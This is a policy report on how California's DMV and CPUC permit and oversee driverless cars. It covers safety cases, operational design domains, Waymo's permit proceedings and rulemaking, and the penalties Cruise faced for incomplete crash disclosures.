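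Some of these requirements address gaps in the mileage test. Under the testing element, the company must explain how it covers situations that its cars have not met on the road. Under the remote operations element, it must report the average and maximum delays on the link between car and staff, and describe how it checked that its operations could tolerate them. Even a long mileage test without incidents would not show what happens when that link fails at a busy junction, unless it happened to fail during the test.

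DMV staff review the case and may bring in outside experts. The department bases this on the statute, which encourages it to consult specialists, and it requires the experts by contract to keep company information confidential. For a deployment application, staff have 30 business days to tell the company whether anything is missing. The company has up to a year from its original application to complete or correct it. Company officers sign its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV does not test the cars itself, and it rejected a suggestion that it should.

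The test for approval is whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk". Under the earlier rules, the test was whether the vehicles were safe to operate on public roads. The new wording is more accurate, since no car is entirely safe, but the DMV has not set a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. Two reviewers could reach different answers on the same case, and a company that the DMV refuses could reasonably ask what risk would have been acceptable.

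The final version also requires less than the April 2025 draft. The draft required a "completed" safety case accompanied by its evidence, while the adopted text requires a comprehensive description of both. The California DMV reasoned that a company refines its safety case for as long as the system exists, and that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. Both points are fair, but the reviewer now starts from the company's account of its evidence and has to know which parts to request in full.

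The draft would have required companies to submit a revised case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. Manufacturers objected that "material" was unclear and that the requirement would be burdensome, and the DMV dropped it. A company now sends an updated description when it applies to change its permit or when the department asks for one. This matters because deployment permits, unlike two-year testing permits, do not expire.

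### How the operational design domain limits the approval

In a deployment application, the company states the operational design domain it wants, including the roads and hours, and lists the conditions its cars cannot handle, such as snow, fog, wet roads or construction zones. It certifies that the cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside that domain, and explains what they will do if conditions change. A car caught in unexpected fog might hand control to a remote driver, or pull out of the traffic lane and stop.

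A DMV approval covers only that domain. The company needs a new approval to add territory, use a different type of road, change its days or hours, remove a listed restriction, add a vehicle model or change the level of automation. It must file an updated safety case and, for a light vehicle, have driven another 25,000 test miles throughout the larger domain. Waymo could therefore start with part of one city and apply repeatedly for more. If the first approval turns out to be a mistake, it affects only a limited set of streets and hours.

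Two features weaken the boundary. First, a company may raise its top speed by up to 15 miles per hour above the permitted speed without approval. A car approved for 50 miles per hour could go 65 on the same type of road, although a crash at 65 releases about 70 percent more energy. Second, the list of changes that need approval omits new versions of the driving software. An update can alter how the car drives everywhere in its domain, yet the DMV might not see a new safety case until the company next wants to expand. Requiring approval for every update would be impractical and could delay safety fixes, so a drafter could require notice, or a new safety case, only for updates that change how the system perceives the road or plans its route.

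The DMV itself set some of the limits on where heavy trucks may drive. They must keep to specified legal routes, and may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations.

### Operating conditions

Several conditions cover emergencies, which San Francisco's taxi drivers had complained the CPUC's safety plans neglected. Since 1 July 2026, applicants for light driverless vehicles have had to certify that they run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever a car is on the road. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and know the car's situation. An officer beside the car must be able to reach the same staff within 30 seconds through a voice link on the vehicle. The staff must then be able to stop the car, move it as directed or let the officer move it.

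Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the company an electronic message. The company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as a power to clear vehicles from emergency zones, but the condition sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car stuck behind a fire engine could remain there without the company having missed the two-minute limit.

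The rules distinguish two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver can steer, brake or accelerate the car, and so needs an individual DMV permit and the same clean driving record as a safety driver. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal while the software keeps driving. An assistant needs a driver's licence and training for each kind of request, but no permit. The rules don't set a ratio of staff to cars. A company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty, and the 30-second limits put some pressure on it to have enough.

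These conditions are easier to enforce than the safety case because an official can check them by, for example, timing a telephone call, without having to evaluate an argument about machine learning.

### Choices in drafting

The California rules combine fixed thresholds with a safety case, in which the company argues that its system is safe. Anyone can check whether a company has driven 50,000 miles, and good lawyers cannot argue the requirement away. But mileage is a weak measure of safety, and it ignores the quality of a company's simulation and engineering. A safety case can take all of this into account if the reviewers are skilled enough to find its flaws. It makes sense to use the threshold to decide who may apply and the safety case to decide who passes.

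Members of the public proposed a stricter rule, under which three accidents would lead to a public hearing and possible suspension. The California DMV refused to adopt a fixed count, preferring to judge the whole system. The refusal was reasonable because a fixed count ignores miles driven. At the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have three crashes in about 1.6 million miles, so a large, careful company could reach the limit before a small, careless one. A limit on crashes per mile would avoid that problem, but a small fleet's rate would be subject to the uncertainty shown in the table.

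One commenter, James Kaen, asked the DMV to merge its permits into a single phase with milestones and to lower the mileage for companies with proven records. The department replied that a single authorisation would make it harder to tailor conditions as domains, technology and local circumstances changed. That is only partly convincing, because an agency can amend a single permit too. A better reason for stages is that a company must produce evidence under safer conditions before it exposes the public to more risk. A safety driver can catch the errors that show up in the first 50,000 miles. The drawback is delay, which also reduces safety if the technology turns out to drive better than people.

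A drafter must also decide what outsiders can see. California publishes its criteria but protects trade secrets and other confidential business information in applications, so the public knows what the DMV asks but not necessarily how a company answered. This makes companies more willing to describe their weaknesses, but it prevents cities and researchers from checking whether the DMV applies "unreasonable risk" the same way to each applicant. The rules already require each plan or report in a deployment application to include a summary of at least two pages with its conclusions. Publishing these summaries would make the process somewhat more open.

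### Objections to the draft

The DMV received 80 written comments on its April 2025 draft, and manufacturers won many of the changes they wanted. They argued that counting every "disengagement" (each time a car left autonomous mode) mixed routine handovers with real failures. The department replaced that measure with one limited to system failures. It also agreed that remote assistants do not drive, and because they change jobs often, it dropped individual permits for them. Companies now review their plans for dealing with emergency crews once a year instead of every quarter. Makers of cars without steering wheels said they could not provide manual controls for firefighters, so that condition now applies only to vehicles that have an override system.

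Truck companies persuaded the California DMV to stop requiring a list of every route, but it kept its limits on slow local roads because of residential streets, school zones and city centres. It also kept the mileage thresholds, the separate stages and its right to use outside experts. Companies had some leverage because California had lost ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for driverless trucks, as CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* notes.

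Local transport agencies, disability advocates and shuttle makers objected that the draft's ban on carrying passengers in larger vehicles would block small driverless buses. The DMV agreed to exempt buses under 14,001 pounds with no more than 15 seats, if a public body or a university runs them or is a partner. San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire departments filed joint comments, and Los Angeles's transport department filed its own. Under the adopted rules, before deployment the company must tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, on which days and at what hours, and must show the DMV a copy, but it does not need the city's consent to get the permit.

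## Running the proceeding that grants or refuses a permit

A city can file a public objection to a company's driverless taxi application at the CPUC, but it has no veto at the DMV. Waymo applied on 12 December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The city objected, and the commissioners approved the application 241 days after Waymo filed it. San Francisco asked them to reconsider, then went to court and lost in January 2025.

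### Advice letters and who decides them

Waymo applied by advice letter, a written request for approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission modelled the procedure on its rules for utilities. It relies on written submissions, without witnesses or a trial-type hearing, and the letter's tier determines who rules on the request.

Tier 1 letters cover minor matters and, under the general rules, can usually take effect on filing. Staff decide Tier 2 letters, and may check only whether the request falls within what the commissioners have already authorised. For Tier 3 letters, staff draft a resolution and the commissioners vote on it. A company's first permit for paid driverless rides requires a Tier 3 letter. Later changes that "materially affect the approaches" in its safety plan, including a larger operational design domain, require only a Tier 2 letter.

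Anyone may protest within 20 days, on six grounds. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists them:

- The company did not give proper notice.
- The request would break a statute or a commission order.
- The letter contains material errors or omissions.
- The commission is already considering the request in a formal proceeding.
- The request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for an advice letter.
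- The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory.

A protest may not reopen an earlier commission order, and it may not rest on policy objections if the request follows existing rules. These limits largely determined the outcome of the cities' arguments.

### What Waymo had to submit

Waymo was already allowed to charge for rides in San Francisco with a safety driver in the car and to give free rides without one. It wanted permission to charge for driverless rides at any hour, in rain and fog, and on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour.

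The 2020 decision on commercial service set the requirements. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), Waymo had to show its DMV permit and a map of its approved domain. It also had to attest that a representative car had spent at least 30 days on California roads since the DMV's approval, and explain how it would tell passengers that the car had no driver and obtain their consent.

The main document was the Passenger Safety Plan, which describes how the company will minimise risks to passengers. The plan must explain how the company will respond to dangers such as a hostile person inside or outside the car, and how it will teach passengers to use the service. Passengers must be able to find the right car, get in and out safely, and reach staff during the ride. The plan must also cover complaints and show that every measure works for passengers with disabilities. A company that lets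 strangers share a car must add measures against assault and harassment, but Waymo did not propose shared rides.

Staff asked whether the plan was complete and its measures reasonable. They praised the signals on the car's roof, which help passengers find their ride and warn other road users of a pick-up. The 2020 decision set no minimum for past performance, so a record of blocking trams or fire engines was not by itself a reason to refuse an application.

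### San Francisco's objections

Staff extended the protest deadline to 30 January 2023, partly at the city's request. They received one protest, from San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office. Los Angeles's transport department and the California Transit Association also sent critical responses. Another 38 letters, from groups including the American Council of the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, supported Waymo.

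San Francisco wanted the commission to create measures of readiness and publish the results for 30 days before each expansion. Until then, it wanted the cars kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and the fleet to grow in fixed steps. The city acknowledged that most of the blocked roads it had recorded did not involve Waymo, but it could not tell whether Waymo drove better or just drove less, because the relevant figures were redacted from the companies' public reports.

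Staff ruled that these were not valid grounds for a protest and treated the filing as an ordinary response. The commission answered the arguments anyway. It refused to cap the fleet or change the domain the DMV had approved, and it sent the requests for data to a separate rulemaking. Los Angeles wanted cities to have permitting power, but the commission replied that it would not delegate its authority over passenger carriers.

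Staff published a draft resolution approving the permit on 11 May 2023, 150 days after Waymo applied. In its request for rehearing, San Francisco (2023) describes a conference on emergency services that at least four commissioners attended on 7 August, three days before the vote. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told them that firefighters had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars getting in their way. Her deputy said the companies expected fire crews to telephone them, though most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls. Waymo disclosed that it had taken an average of 10 minutes to retrieve a stranded car, based on 58 cases. Nicholson replied that a fire can double in size in one minute.

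KSL's *San Francisco 'robotaxi' service by autonomous vehicles gets greenlight for 24/7 operations* reports that the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one on 10 August. They set no limits on area, hours or fleet size beyond the DMV's.

### The disputed crash rate

San Francisco had also calculated that Waymo's cars appeared to have injury crashes more often than average human drivers. The commission rejected the calculation. The city had scaled up data from six months of driving, an estimated 1.9 million miles, to 100 million miles and compared the result with a national average that mixes city streets with rural roads and motorways.

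The calculation seemed to rest on two crashes, both with a safety driver in the Waymo. In June 2022, another driver swerved around a merging Waymo and later claimed injuries from contact with a pickup truck. Waymo reported that its car touched nothing. In July 2022, another car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red arrow and drove off, and the safety driver reported back pain.

The commission was right about the sample. Two crashes in 1.9 million miles is a rate of about 105 per 100 million miles, but with so few crashes the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 380. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 190 police-reported crashes of all kinds per 100 million miles. The human rate for injury crashes must be lower, so it very probably lies inside the interval. The objection about blame is weaker for the July crash. Human averages also include drivers who were hit from behind,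 so removing such crashes only from Waymo's record would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

The commission's finding that Waymo had a good safety record relied on equally thin data. It noted that Waymo's cars had injured nobody in California while driving without a safety driver. Even if all 1.9 million miles had been driverless, having no injury crashes would rule out only injury-crash rates above about 158 per 100 million miles. Neither side could show whether the cars were safer than human drivers, so the outcome depended on what each had to prove. Waymo had to show that its plan was complete and reasonable, while the city had to show danger from data it mostly could not see.

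### The rehearing request and the court

On 16 August 2023, San Francisco asked the commission to suspend its approval, and on 11 September it asked for a rehearing. It argued that an advice letter was too informal a procedure for such a decision, that the commission had failed in its duty to protect the public, and that the commission should have reviewed the environmental effects. The commission modified the resolution that November but left the permit in place. The city and the county's transport authority then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which upheld the permit on 14 January 2025.

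The court deferred to the commission largely because California's constitution created it and gave it broad powers. Perkins Coie explains that the commission's findings carry a "strong presumption" of correctness, and that a court overturns them only if no reasonable person could have reached them. Under that standard, the commission could focus on passengers and leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. The commission could also choose its own procedure, and its 2020 decision had already called for a Tier 3 letter.

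The court also accepted that Waymo had a good safety record, because the incidents in the evidence were few and fairly minor. It had to decide only whether the commission's conclusion was reasonable, not whose crash statistics were better. Isolated traffic violations did not change the result, since the commission refuses permits only for repeated or egregious violations.

The court gave weight to the fact that nobody had challenged the 2020 decision. San Francisco's agencies had asked the commission to reconsider it, in SFMTA's *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*, so the court presumably meant that nobody had sued over it. This puts objectors in a difficult position, because the 2020 decision fixed the test for permits before any company in California held one for paid driverless rides, and before the incidents the city complained of. But Waymo had prepared its application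 to meet published requirements, and changing them midway would have been unfair to it. The commission could still have changed the rules for every company at once, and it had kept the power to modify or suspend Waymo's permit.

### Expansion by staff decision

The table shows how long the commission spent on the first permits and the later expansions. The Cruise dates come from the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

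| Application | Who decided | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first permit | Commissioners | 5 Nov 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo, first permit | Commissioners | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| Waymo, parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | Staff | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo, San José and more of the Peninsula | Staff | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
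| Waymo, rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California | Staff | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

Staff decisions were much faster until 2026. The last approval came 266 days after the DMV approved the same expansion, but Waymo took 68 of those days to file with the CPUC.

San Diego's transit system protested the 2026 application. It feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say and warned of harm to taxi businesses, as did its taxicab advisory committee in a separate protest. Staff found that neither protest stated valid grounds.

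On 1 May, 93 days after the filing, staff asked Waymo how it kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders during major disruptions. The question about disruptions resembles the transit system's concern about the power outage, so the protest may have influenced staff, though they did not credit it. Waymo answered in two weeks. Staff then reopened the letter for comment, received eight supportive responses and no protests, and took another 78 days to approve it.

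The commission had at one point suspended Waymo's request (Campbell 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). The commission describes suspension as a common way for staff to get more time, and a company keeps its existing permits meanwhile. San Diego officials have continued to press for local control, renewing the call in November after an incident at a trolley station (Murga 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

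Oddly, the tiers now allow a large expansion to get less scrutiny than a first permit. The commissioners voted on Waymo's first permit, which covered San Francisco and part of one neighbouring county. Staff decided on the expansion that reached as far as the Mexican border, and they could check only whether the updated safety plan met rules from 2020. Objectors can ask the commissioners to review a staff decision. Several did in 2024, but the commissioners upheld it.

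### The rulemaking that was meant to hear the policy arguments

Commission staff told San Diego's transit system to take its policy arguments to R.25-08-013, the rulemaking on driverless passenger service that the commission opened on 28 August 2025. A rulemaking can change the tests that every later application must meet, so arguments for a fleet limit or a performance threshold belong there.

The proceeding began with a published list of questions, which companies, cities, airports and unions answered in writing. In December, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Setting Prehearing Conference* (2025) called the parties to a meeting on the scope and schedule. Judge Robert Mason presided on 9 January 2026, and Matthew Baker, the commissioner in charge of the case, attended. The last replies arrived on 17 February. Baker's proposed Track 1A decision,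 on how the commission administers its permits, came 199 days later, on 4 September. The proposal left the question of children riding alone for another decision.

The table compares what the parties wanted with the September draft.

| Issue | Companies | Cities, airports and unions | September draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions from limousine rules | Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen wanted them to last as long as the permit | No recorded objection | Last as long as the permit unless the facts change |
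| Publishing where pilot services may drive | Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla opposed a new duty | Los Angeles, Santa Monica and San Francisco's agencies wanted it | Companies must supply maps, hours, road types, speeds and weather limits for publication |
| Another 30 days on the road after a domain grows | Waymo and Zoox opposed it | Los Angeles wanted it for major changes, such as adding freeways | Not required |
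| Pilot services at airports | Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla wanted them, with the airport's consent | San Francisco's airport wanted written consent, made public; taxi drivers wanted a moratorium | Allowed with written consent, which staff publish |
| Separate data on airport trips | Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla opposed it | Los Angeles, taxi drivers and the service workers' union wanted it | Not required |
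| Passenger notice for a new vehicle design | Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen opposed new duties | No recorded position | Company must update its notice and consent plan |

The companies won most of the procedural points, while the cities mainly gained more public information. Tesla argued that a company's driving limits were trade secrets, but the commission answered that the DMV already publishes similar details for other permits. It left the underlying technical information confidential.

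On the 30-day question, the CPUC adopted Waymo's reasoning that the rule is meant to give a fleet road experience before it carries passengers, and that an established company already has that experience. This does not fully answer Los Angeles's objection, because months of driving on city streets do not give a fleet experience on freeways. After these comments, the DMV adopted a rule that a light vehicle must drive 25,000 test miles across an enlarged domain, which now covers part of the gap.

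The commissioners seem to have adopted a changed version of the September draft in early December 2026. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reports that the commission voted five to nothing and dropped its own approval step for airport rides. 洗车日 (2026), in *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*, which an AI system wrote, also describes a December decision under which permit holders need only the airport's consent and an emailed notice to the CPUC. The September draft would have made driverless services wait for a staff notice or decision before serving each airport. Both reports are weak evidence, but they agree on this change, which favours the companies. They cover only airports, so what happened to the rest of the draft is less certain.

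### What the arguments and the delays produced

San Francisco's arguments in 2023 added no limits to Waymo's permit, but they had some effect elsewhere. In May 2023 the commissioner in charge cited the city's protests when opening work on new reporting requirements, which the commission adopted in November 2024. The August conference also produced figures on fleet size and retrieval times that the city had repeatedly requested. Almost three years later, in 2026, the DMV, the agency with authority over the cars, required a staffed emergency line and a voice link on the car, which address the fire department's complaint about telephones.

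Delay also had drawbacks. In 2023 they were modest, because Waymo was already giving free driverless rides and the wait mainly postponed fares. In 2026 whole regions waited for a service that groups representing blind people had asked the commission to allow. If the cars are safer than human drivers, the wait also led to some avoidable injuries, though nobody can calculate how many from the application. In the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, Steven Greenhut calls the state's permitting notoriously slow but welcomes signs of progress.

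Track 1A continues to shift decisions from commissioners to staff, and the September draft extended this shift to most airport services. The shift makes sense for routine exemptions. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted commissioners to keep most decisions on restoring permits, but the draft did not adopt their proposal.

An outsider can spot a slow proceeding from the dates on its filings. The 78 days after the last comment period in 2026 are a warning sign because no public filing explains them, whereas the two weeks Waymo took to answer questions produced new information. An empty proceeding is harder to recognise because it may still attract many comments. One sign is that the agency rejects the same kind of protest each time without considering whether the facts have changed, as the CPUC did with policy objections in 2023 and 2026. Another is that the public takes part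 where its arguments have the least effect. The public gave hours of live comment before the 2023 vote on Waymo's permit but sent only three written comments on Track 1A, where policy was open to change.

The commission could fix much of this without slowing routine approvals. It could add a ground of protest for safety evidence that did not exist when it wrote the rule, and send those protests to the commissioners. It could also require staff to publish a reason and a new target date whenever they suspend a letter. Ride-hail drivers and local officials pressed the commission for local control in 2026, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. The commission has said it will not hand over its authority, so local control would probably require the Legislature to act.

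## Getting information from the company

San Francisco lost its argument about crash rates in 2023 partly because it could not see Waymo's figures. The CPUC could see them because companies must supply information to keep a CPUC permit. The commission has four ways to get that information.

| Channel | Legal basis | What the company hands over | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Permit conditions in the CPUC's 2020 and 2024 decisions | Trips, miles, incidents, stopped cars | Every quarter |
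| Incident reports | DMV rules and a federal order; the permit requires copies for the CPUC | Details of a crash | Within 10 days for the DMV, in as little as one day for the federal regulator |
| Data requests | The CPUC's general power to supervise carriers | Whatever staff specify | When staff ask |
| Inspection | Section 425 of the Public Utilities Code | Books, records and correspondence | On the commission's order or direction |

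The regulator receives regular and incident reports without having to ask, but the company writes them. The regulator's staff can get raw material such as video through a data request, which is a formal demand for specified information, but only if they know to ask for it.

Inspection gives regulators the most access, because officials examine the records directly. Section 425, which the CPUC cites among its powers over driverless taxis, covers any records or correspondence that a carrier keeps. The commission can extend the power to companies that control the carrier, which for Waymo would include Alphabet. The section lists "memoranda" and "papers" and doesn't mention data, but "records" is probably broad enough to cover driving logs and camera footage.

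A duty of honesty applies to all four channels. Under Rule 1.1 of the commission's procedural rules, anyone who does business with it agrees "never to mislead the Commission or its staff". According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), a company can break this rule unintentionally by leaving out a fact that staff need to understand an event.

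### What Cruise told its regulators

The ruling concerned a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. At about 9:30 p.m. a human driver hit a pedestrian at 5th and Market streets, throwing the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran the pedestrian over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

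The next day Jose Alvarado of Cruise called Ashlyn Kong, an analyst at the CPUC. Alvarado said the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted Cruise's remote staff, but he did not mention that it had moved again.

The DMV also got an incomplete account. According to its suspension order, its staff met Cruise on 3 October and watched a video that ended at the first stop. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, which the department learned of from another government agency. It then asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that employees had meant to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

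CPUC staff did not yet know about the dragging when they sent Cruise a data request on 5 October. The request worked because it asked for video as well as a description. At a meeting with the DMV on 11 October, staff learned that the department was trying to get a longer video. Cruise told them on 18 October that it was preparing the footage, and delivered it the next day. Dilgassa (2023), the analyst who sent the request, swore in *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* to having received no offer of the video from Cruise before then.

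On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which also stopped its CPUC authorisation. Cruise said in a blog post that day that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The CPUC called this misleading, because Cruise had withheld the full account for 15 days.

### The penalty and the alternatives

On 1 December 2023 the commission ordered Cruise to show cause, which means to appear at a hearing and explain why it should not be penalised. The order listed several penalty sections, each of which allows every day of a continuing violation to count as a separate offence. The table gives the maximum penalty under each section for one violation lasting 15 days.

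| Section of the Public Utilities Code | Maximum per offence | For 15 days | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5411 | $5,000 | $75,000 | A criminal offence; also covers officers and employees, who can face up to three months in jail |
| 5378(b) | $7,500 | $112,500 | Replaces suspending or revoking the permit |
| 2107 | $100,000 | $1,500,000 | Written for public utilities, where no other penalty applies |

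In January 2024, Cruise asked the commission to replace the hearing with a dispute resolution process, and offered to pay $75,000 and report more data (Cruise, 2024). Judge Robert Mason refused, writing that Cruise was the only party and so would be negotiating "against and with itself" (CPUC, *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC*, 2024). He ordered the company to explain why it should not pay $112,500, or a higher sum under section 2107.

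Local News Matters reported that at the hearing on 6 February, a Quinn Emanuel lawyer agreed that an "us versus them" attitude to regulators had existed at all levels of Cruise. The firm's 191-page report had concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That finding had no bearing on whether Cruise broke Rule 1.1. The firm had also represented General Motors, Cruise's parent. Judge Mason noted that Cruise was mostly offering data that the commission could demand anyway. When he asked about the $112,500, Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, immediately agreed to pay it.

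*Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024) opposed the settlement, objecting that the commission was relying on reports Cruise had paid for, one of them heavily redacted. The city wanted the commission to develop its own account of the crash and to set standards for how quickly companies must hand over complete video and audio. The second request addressed the actual failure, since a full recording would have immediately corrected what was said in the telephone call.

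The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*, 2024). Cruise also agreed to send collision reports for crashes in California to the CPUC. The commission did not conduct the separate investigation the city wanted, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

Kachwala and Shepardson reported that the commission called $112,500 the maximum allowable, but it was the maximum under section 5378(b) only for one violation a day. The order had also asked whether Cruise had committed several continuing offences, which would have multiplied the total. Section 2107 would have allowed a much larger fine, but a court might have rejected it because another section already sets a penalty for passenger carriers. In 2013 the commission used section 2107 to fine a utility, Pacific Gas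 and Electric, $14.35 million for violating Rule 1.1 in the way it corrected a mistake in its gas pipeline records, and a state appeal court upheld the fine.

Federal authorities imposed larger penalties than the CPUC. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The state and federal penalties totaled about $2.1 million, and Cruise separately paid the victim $8 million.

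### Whether such sums deter

General Motors reported an adjusted loss of about $2.7 billion on Cruise for 2023, or about $5,000 a minute. The CPUC's penalty equaled about 22 minutes of that loss. It was still large for the commission, whose fines on all transport companies totaled $175,000 in 2022, according to SFist.

The suspension harmed the company far more. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off hundreds of people. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

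But the threat of suspension can also give a company a reason to hide the worst details of a bad crash. If hiding them has an even chance of success, then to deter it, the penalty for being caught must be at least twice what the company would save. A fine of $7,500 a day is far below that for a company with a large fleet. A regulator could encourage disclosure by making the penalty for withholding information much heavier than the consequences of reporting the same crash promptly and fully.

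### Uber's refusal to answer

The CPUC had already shown that it could fine a company far more for withholding information. In a December 2019 safety report, Uber disclosed 5,981 reports of sexual assault on its American rides in 2017 and 2018. A CPUC judge ordered the company to answer detailed questions about them, including who the witnesses were and how to contact them. Uber refused, saying this would violate victims' privacy, and some victims' advocates agreed. In December 2020 the judge fined Uber $59 million, more than 500 times what Cruise later paid, and threatened to suspend its permit.

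The parties settled a year later for about $9 million, of which only $150,000 was a penalty. The rest went to the state's fund for victims and to preventing sexual violence in the industry. Uber agreed to supply the data in anonymous form, and victims could choose whether the commission's investigators contacted them.

The commission got most of what it needed, but the dispute took two years, partly because the original request asked for identities as well as facts. Uber would have had a much weaker reason to refuse a request for anonymous records, with contact only by consent.

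### Replacing disengagement counts

For about a decade, the best-known data on driverless cars in California were the DMV's annual disengagement reports. Companies testing cars reported how many times the software failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Journalists divided the miles driven by that count and ranked the companies.

The ranking meant little because companies decided for themselves which takeovers safety had required. Testing conditions also mattered, since a company that tested on quiet suburban roads would report fewer takeovers than one that tested in central San Francisco, and a cautious driver would take over more often than a relaxed one. The reports gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers, which is the opposite of what a safety driver should learn. They did not cover commercial service, and a car without a safety driver has nobody in it to take over.

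Small numbers of disengagements made comparisons less reliable. In the reports for 2019, Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had one disengagement every 18,050 miles and Waymo had one every 13,219, so Baidu had the better rate. But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. The 95 percent confidence interval for its figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, which includes Waymo's figure.

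The DMV's rules of April 2026 replaced the count with four measures that companies must report: failures of the driving system, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles travelled. According to TTNews' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, the December 2025 draft called for monthly failure reports for driverless testing and quarterly ones for commercial service. The draft also required a company that receives a police notice about a traffic violation by one of its cars to send the contents to the DMV within 72 hours.

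Immobilisation and hard braking can happen with nobody aboard, so these measures still work once the safety driver has gone. Sensors record hard braking, which leaves less to the company's judgement, and the mileage figures can be used to calculate rates for commercial fleets. Hard braking is ambiguous, because a car that stops sharply for a child is right to do so. A company could also improve its figures by tuning the car to brake less. Staff should therefore read the rate alongside the crash reports.

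### What the CPUC now collects

In their reports to the CPUC, companies gave quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints, so staff could not see when or where most incidents happened. Companies didn't have to give details of cars that stopped in traffic without crashing, although such stops were San Francisco's main complaint. Meanwhile, driverless passenger service grew from under 10,000 miles a quarter in 2022 to more than two million by the spring of 2024.

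The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires a separate record for each incident, with its time and coordinates. It defines a "stoppage event" as a stop that lasts a set time and from which the car needs outside help to continue. Each event of two minutes or more needs an individual record, including whether the car blocked a travel lane, a bus or tram, a crosswalk or a fire engine. If staff had to go out to the car, the company must report when they left and arrived. In 2023, Waymo's average retrieval time became public only through a special conference. The CPUC now collects such averages for the whole fleet, along with totals for stops of 30 seconds or more.

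Companies wanted to report only cars that their staff had to retrieve in person. San Francisco suggested that every call for remote help might be worth reporting. The two-minute threshold falls between these positions and still covers a car that blocks an ambulance for three minutes before a remote worker frees it. The city also wanted monthly reports, but the commission chose quarterly ones after Cruise said monthly reporting would mean hiring more people. Commission staff can send a data request if they need information sooner.

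Companies carrying passengers in the pilot programme must file the full reports once they exceed 300 trips in a quarter. Waymo and Cruise objected to letting staff revise the reporting forms because they saw this as making policy without a vote. The commission replied that otherwise every adjustment would need a formal proceeding.

Companies in commercial service must send the CPUC the same unredacted crash reports that they send NHTSA. This avoids duplicate paperwork and can alert the CPUC to a serious crash within a day. But it would not have caught Cruise's omission, because the federal reports left out the same information. Requiring companies to preserve and submit the complete video of any injury crash would do more, and they would not have to judge which parts were important.

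### Trade secrets and public access

San Francisco's transport agency found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on 20 December 2025, the day of a power outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo then voluntarily disclosed that 829 of its cars had been operating in the affected area and had stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m. The two counts measure different things, but the city had clearly seen only a fraction of the problem.

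Waymo said that in 96 percent of these stops the car drove on without anyone retrieving it. The city calculated that up to 64 stops had needed someone to help in person, but it could not find out where those stops happened or how long they lasted. Waymo had claimed confidentiality for those details in its reports to the CPUC, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city wanted the data to plan for earthquakes and fires, and to check, for example, whether a company's depot was too close to a fire station.

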